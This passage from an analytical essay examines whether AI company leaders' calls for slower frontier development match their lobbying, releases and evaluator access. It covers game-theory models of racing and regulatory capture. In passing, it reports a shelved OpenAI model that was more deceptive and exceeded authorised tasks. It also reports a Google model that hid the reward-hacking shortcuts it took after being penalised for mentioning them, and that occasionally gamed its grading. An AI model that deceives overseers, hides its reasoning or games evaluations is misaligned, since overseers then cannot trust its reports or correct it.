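| 7. It told Congress that misconfiguration explained Claude's hacking | Could have handled it better | None, but it bears on candour |
| 8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better | None: this is a belief |
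| 9. It circulated the draft bill | Could have handled it better | None, but it contradicts Anthropic's published position on preemption |

Amodei also pointed out that items 1 to 4 came before his September call. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, since a leader can change his mind and can't undo last year's contracts, but it has little bearing on what Anthropic did in the following months. If Claude leads a quarter of the company's development work and the company keeps raising that share, Anthropic is still accelerating the process its chief executive wants to slow. The only limit it has announced on that process is a modest 14-day wait.

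Anthropic wrote a compliance framework to meet California's SB 53 and kept its own, more demanding policy separate, so it can change the stricter policy without the same legal risk. This flexibility helps a company that is still learning what works, but it also leaves Anthropic's most important promises voluntary, even where a law exists to enforce them.

On items 7 to 9 Amodei took responsibility, though he seems to have regarded some rate of error as normal. He then offered a list of his own, of decisions that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. It included:

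- supporting SB 53, at a time when he said this was politically dangerous for the company
- very strong filters against biological weapons, after Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials and blocked possible attempts at misuse
- delaying Mythos, the model with exceptional hacking skills
- the June essay on legislation
- the clash with the Department of War
- supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China
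- detailed public reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He wrote that these "far outweigh the list you've made". Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei's examples are not equally good evidence. Refusing Chinese customers and holding back Mythos gave up revenue, and the filters annoy legitimate users, so an insincere company would have had reason to avoid all three. Support for export controls is harder to interpret because they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. An essay is weak evidence because publishing one requires almost no sacrifice. If Calvin's first four items do not count because they came before September, most of Amodei's do not count either. Both lists mainly describe Anthropic before it called for a slowdown. The January delay,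 the release pause and the staff transfers, which Amodei announced a month later, are better evidence of what the company did afterwards.

### OpenAI shelves one model and releases another

OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking, nine days before Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had abandoned the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

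Holding the model back was expensive because OpenAI had already paid to train it. No law required the decision, and the reason OpenAI gave made its own product look bad. A company interested only in appearances could have blamed a technical delay. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in safety, because few customers want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new model. The delay would count as pacing if OpenAI used it to fix the faults in GPT-6.1, and the company said in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. But Altman had not specified a pace, so neither the shelving nor the later release shows whether he kept his word about pacing the frontier.

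OpenAI continued to sell products during the pause in training its most capable models, and Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the pause. Selling products was consistent with the pause, because new products can use existing models, and with Amodei's plan, which was about how fast capabilities improve. But product revenue pays for larger models, and OpenAI showed no sign of trying to reduce that revenue.

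OpenAI went further than Anthropic on its share offering. Altman said in September that OpenAI would stay private in 2026 because of its safety work, though by early December that promise would expire in less than four weeks. OpenAI deserves more credit than Anthropic for this only if safety was the real reason.

OpenAI's progress on evaluators is less clear. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment but set no deadline. Companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company could meet that pledge with a ten-day test like the one METR ran on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any access for evaluators like the desks and internal tools that METR received at Anthropic. Altman's promise has not yet been tested because it has no deadline, but "we will do the same" looks less credible with each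 month that passes.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October, less than four weeks after Altman made that promise, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

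The researchers rejected OpenAI's account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

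Both accounts could be partly true. Any AI company needs rules about secrets, and an employee can break them even when talking to a legitimate evaluator for a good reason. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

The case matters for Altman's promise even if OpenAI was right about the rules, because an embedded evaluator learns a lot from employees who mention things nobody thought to put in a report. After October, OpenAI's staff had reason to wonder what they could safely tell METR. The company could address this by publishing a rule that protects what employees tell an authorised evaluator. The employee reporting channel it opened in September does not protect those conversations, because it runs inside the company.

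### Google after Hassabis's endorsement

Google kept developing and releasing its Gemini 4 models. On 13 October it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which disclosed that during one training run Google had accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts when it mentioned them in its written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

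Publishing this was useful because OpenAI and other developers also read their models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and could make the same mistake. Google also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although it had occasionally tried to game its grading during training. The document discloses much more than Google's first account of Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025. However, it is about how to make a model safely, and Google did not say that it would develop the next one more slowly.

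Google does not seem to have publicly promised to do so anywhere else, or to have announced embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed and Altman accepted. Outsiders may be testing Gemini under arrangements Google has not described. In 2025 it named several of the testers of Gemini 2.5 only after British parliamentarians complained. But Pichai, Walker or Kavukcuoglu could have committed the company with a short statement at any time after 12 September, and there is no public sign that any of them did.

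Google has not yet disclosed most of its lobbying since Hassabis's endorsement, because companies report federal lobbying quarterly. The report for July to September covers only 18 days after the endorsement, and the next is not due until 20 January 2027. Google had opposed the evaluations in the Massachusetts bill before the endorsement, and does not appear to have changed its position while legislators were still negotiating in December. The bill would have given outsiders regular access to Google's most capable models. Supporting it was one of the few ways Google could have acted on Amodei's first step without giving any rival an advantage.

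## Explanations for the gap between words and conduct

Google objected to the independent evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, and it does not appear to have changed its position after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. The company may be afraid of falling behind, it may want lighter rules, or the people who run its lobbying may never have agreed with Hassabis. Outsiders can't see the company's reasons directly, but they can work out how it would act under each explanation and check whether it does.

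| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The leaders are sincere but trapped by competition | Their companies won't slow down alone, but support rules that bind every rival |
| They want rules that favour their own firms | Their companies back rules that weigh on others and resist rules that weigh on themselves |
| The warnings are marketing | Warnings cost little, help to sell something, and lead to few sacrifices |
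| They changed their minds on new evidence | Positions change after relevant events, and lobbying soon changes too |
| The chief executive and the lobbying staff pull apart | Company papers ask for less than the chief executive does, until he steps in |

Several of these can be true at once, even of one person, and an explanation that fits Google may fit OpenAI badly.

### Trapped by competition

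The leaders usually blame competition. An example with invented payoffs shows how competition could keep two firms from slowing down even if both would prefer to. The table gives one firm's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm slows | 4 | 1 |
| The firm races | 5 | 2 |

If the rival slows, the firm gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If the rival races, the firm gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A firm always gets 1 more by racing, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to slow doesn't solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise.

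Now suppose a government fines any firm it catches racing, and catches each racing firm with probability *p*. A fine of *F* then costs a racing firm *p* × *F* on average. Slowing is the better choice once *p* × *F* exceeds 1, the gain from racing without a fine. The chance of detection must therefore exceed 50% if the fine is 2, but only 10% if the fine is 10.

Outside inspection matters because a company can race internally, using an unreleased model to build the next one. An embedded evaluator makes that much easier to detect. But if there is no fine, the expected fine, *p* × *F*, is zero no matter what the evaluator sees, which is why Karpf objected when Amodei compared METR to a bank supervisor. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, but probably a small one compared with the value of being first.

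The payoffs also suggest a test of sincerity. A trapped firm should want the fine, because a rule that makes both firms slow down raises its payoff from 2 to 4. Anthropic passes because it supported the Massachusetts evaluations and Amodei asked for a compulsory waiting period. OpenAI and Google do worse, because both opposed SB 1047, which would have bound every large developer doing business in California, and both later objected to the Massachusetts evaluations. They could answer that neither bill would have slowed the race and that both were badly designed. But a company that felt trapped would then have had a strong reason to propose a better bill.

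The result changes if the rival is in another country, pays no fine, and races. The firm at home still slows if *p* × *F* exceeds 1, but it now gets 1, whereas it would have got 2 without the rule. The firm that previously wanted the rule now wants it removed, and its government may too. Amodei's condition that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China follows the same logic.

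That lead may be worth more than it looks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a published scenario in which a follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's model, both figures can hold only if about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, which supplies fewer of them once it stops. Gan also models an agreement between two countries to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to break out. In the main example, the agreement can hold for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement can't hold at all. The numbers are illustrative, but they make cheap monitoring look at least as important as diplomacy.

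### Whether self-interest could be enough

The payoff table treats racing as a single choice, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this and care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race forever. In a middle range, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, endless racing is not stable, because a firm would do better by holding back.

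If the three leaders believe the danger is as great as they say, the model suggests that self-interest might already have slowed them down. Their best explanation for not slowing down is that they can't see what their rivals have. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced this problem slightly by publishing their perplexity figures.

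*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives more reason to think that competition matters. It models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe if the laboratories race. In the model, a common rule that served their joint interests would extend the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If they kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only to about 54%. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly.

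Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, since it provides for audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. That seems right, but Gan's model can't show that competition explains the companies' behaviour, because Gan chose a strength of competition that would make the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

### The race to the top

Amodei in effect proposes to escape the trap by changing the payoffs. If careful work won a firm staff and customers worth more than 1, the firm would do better by being careful than by racing, even without a fine. He calls this a race to the top, and in his November essay he insists that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

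His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. The history of safety policies partly supports him, since OpenAI and Google both published one within eight months of Anthropic's. But they also added exceptions that apply when rivals are careless, within six months of Anthropic doing so, which suggests that companies may copy the weakening of a policy as readily as its adoption.

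Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but thinks it can mislead. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to show that they fit in, and other companies will then overestimate how much the practice matters to the people they want to hire.

Amodei admits the larger difficulty, which is that a company that stays in front to set an example also pushes everyone else to go faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests how this might happen. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers played a racing game over at least five rounds. In each round a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move a step and a half and earn more, but run a greater risk of a setback at the end. The researchers capped that risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

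They had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the state of the race did. Players took more risks after their opponent had taken them, and tended to take more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the players were volunteers in a game, not chief executives. Still, the result fits the early history of chatbots well, and it suggests that a sincere fear of AI may do little to restrain a leader whose company is behind.

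In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up part of its lead and keep part of its influence. That is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

### Rules that suit the companies

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often mean opposite things. Some mean that established firms want strict rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, while others mean that they want weak rules or none.

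For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024, mostly with people in American and European research and advocacy groups. They approached nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried about weak or absent rules, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of these three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run might cost a billion dollars. Another said developers had no market to protect because they had yet to make a commercial success of AI. This second argument had become much weaker by September 2026, by which time Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row.

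Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. A company sets the agenda when it publishes its own safety policy before legislators write theirs, or when it persuades them that the urgent question is how to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have presented themselves as important to national security. Foreign competition can therefore be both a real constraint on the companies and a useful argument when they lobby legislators.

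Wei and colleagues also wrote that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. They cited press reports for this, including Perrigo's on OpenAI's EU lobbying, so their claim adds little independent evidence. A systematic comparison of public and private positions would be very useful, but nobody seems to have published one. Two studies from 2026 examine closely related questions in different ways.

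Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, with claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" among the most common. These cases show what journalists reported companies doing when regulation was in the news, but they don't measure how much influence the companies had.

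*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 written comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to American federal agencies. One theory of regulatory capture holds that businesses win by overwhelming officials with technical material. In these comments, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, after adjusting for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little sign of capture through public comments alone. That is mildly reassuring, but it covered only comments that anyone can read, and OpenAI sent its white paper on the EU law to officials privately.

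The companies' conduct better fits the fear that rules will be weak. Google asked the EU to regulate the most capable models only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws. In July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a milder version of a Massachusetts bill than the one Anthropic had backed weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

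There is also some evidence for the other kind of capture. That same month, Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* that an international forum led by the United States should certify countries and companies, and that those that comply should get access to frontier models and markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that start-ups lack the lawyers and security teams that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have for such a process. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted everyone below a high threshold.

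A rule that suits a large company can still be a good rule, and opponents of regulation have interests too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes firms that allege "regulatory capture" to avoid being regulated. LeCun had an interest of this kind in 2023, though that alone didn't make him wrong.

The leaders need not be cynical for any of this to happen. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies tend to end up with leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from building it. Such people could oppose a strict law because they sincerely but mistakenly thought it excessive, and they could get rich as a result of that mistake.

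### Warnings as marketing

Trent (2026) makes this charge bluntly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "It is called 'existential risk.'" The timing of the September essay supports his argument, because Amodei was calling AI dangerously powerful while his company prepared to sell shares and, according to Karpf, boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. To an investor, both claims mean that AI will be able to do almost anything.

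A slowdown could also help the companies commercially. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, suggests that it might delay stricter laws, give overstretched companies time to make money from their existing models, and provide a respectable excuse if progress was stalling anyway. The last suggestion does not hold up, because OpenAI's figures show its models improving much faster in 2026 than before, and its autumn results in mathematics did not look like a plateau.

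Marketing also explains warnings that require no sacrifice much better than decisions that do. The signatories of the extinction statement gave up nothing by signing it. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, and criticised it, which is not how companies normally advertise.

Researchers had already tried to sort cheap statements from expensive ones. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which described four ways to make a signal costly. The companies have since supplied examples of most:

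- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic did this with its 2023 promise to pause, and the embarrassment turned out to be bearable.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for instance on facilities for testing models.
- Installment costs fall due over time. Continuing access for outside evaluators is one, and so is the extra computing power that OpenAI now spends on monitoring.
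- Reducible costs are paid early, but the sender may earn them back. A company that invests in making its models easier to understand may end up with a better product.

The paper criticised OpenAI's release of ChatGPT for setting off "frantic corner-cutting", and praised Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released something similar. It classed this delay as an installment cost. Anthropic could never recover the early customers it gave up. But the competition explanation would also predict that Anthropic would stop waiting once a rival had released a product. The delay therefore showed that Anthropic would decline to start a race, but it didn't show that Anthropic would stay out of a race that others had started.

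Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, co-wrote the paper, and Altman fell out with her over it. The Decoder, citing a *New Yorker* report based on a source familiar with the events, says that he played board members against each other to try to force her out, shortly before the board dismissed him. Toner later said that the press had made too much of the paper and that the board had wider reasons to distrust him. Even so, Altman evidently thought it mattered who looked careful.

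A signal is also less useful if a company can fake it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how hard it would be to send a given signal without doing what it stands for. By that standard, OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety was a poor signal because outsiders had no way to check it, whereas giving a METR employee a desk is harder to fake.

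### Changed minds

Amodei's change of position in September is the best example of a leader responding to evidence. He cited two events, and METR's later calculations supported his account of one of them. Within weeks, Anthropic had let evaluators in. His claim that a pause would have been premature in 2023 at least makes his earlier and later positions consistent.

The explanation is a poor fit for Altman's turn against licensing between 2023 and 2025. Models became far more capable in those years, which strengthened the case for licensing.

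It is harder to tell whether Hassabis changed his mind. He made a considered argument against a pause in 2023. In 2026 he endorsed pacing, which is different from a pause, so his view may not have changed, and he gave no reasons that would show whether it had.

If new evidence changes a company's views, its lobbying should change too. Anthropic was still circulating its weak draft bill after Amodei's essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that some ideas, including those in the essay, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino and objects that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. Cimino's explanation is plausible for a waiting period between models, but it does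 not cover the power to block a dangerous release, which Amodei had requested in June.

### Chief executives and their lobbyists

Google fits this explanation best. Hassabis talks about the dangers of AI, Walker runs the lobbying, and neither reports to the other. Nothing public shows that they disagree, but both men could be saying what they believe and Google could still act as it has.

This explanation fits OpenAI worst, because Altman himself rejected compulsory approval in front of a Senate committee rather than leaving it to his staff.

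Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation and that it was time to judge the company by what it did. Amodei replied in a long post, which 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) summarises. His admission that he had not read the draft bill was only part of what he said, but it made Anthropic look like a clear case of a gap between words and conduct. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, had thought that the bill read like business interests winning out over safety, and an inattentive chief executive could be one way for that to happen.

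Amodei replied that in 2024 he had drafted several alternative designs for SB 1047, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He believed the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He also said Anthropic had since pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in several states, including Florida, Tennessee and Utah.

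This shows he made an effort, which is to his credit, but it also weakens the excuse. The 2024 letter asked California to give up its power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. That request may have been a compromise to save the bill, as he suggests, but he can't attribute it to lobbyists who had strayed from his position.

The post drew almost 1.9 million views and a lot of anger, much of it from people asking why the head of a private company was designing American law. Amodei had meant to show that he cared about regulation, but many readers took it as an admission of regulatory capture.

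He described the federal draft as a lesser effort to put Anthropic's ideas into legislative language at the request of some congressional offices. He said that in a serious campaign he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He now promises to be personally involved in state and federal legislation in the coming months. If inattention was the problem, Anthropic's next federal draft should be much closer to his November essay than the last one was.
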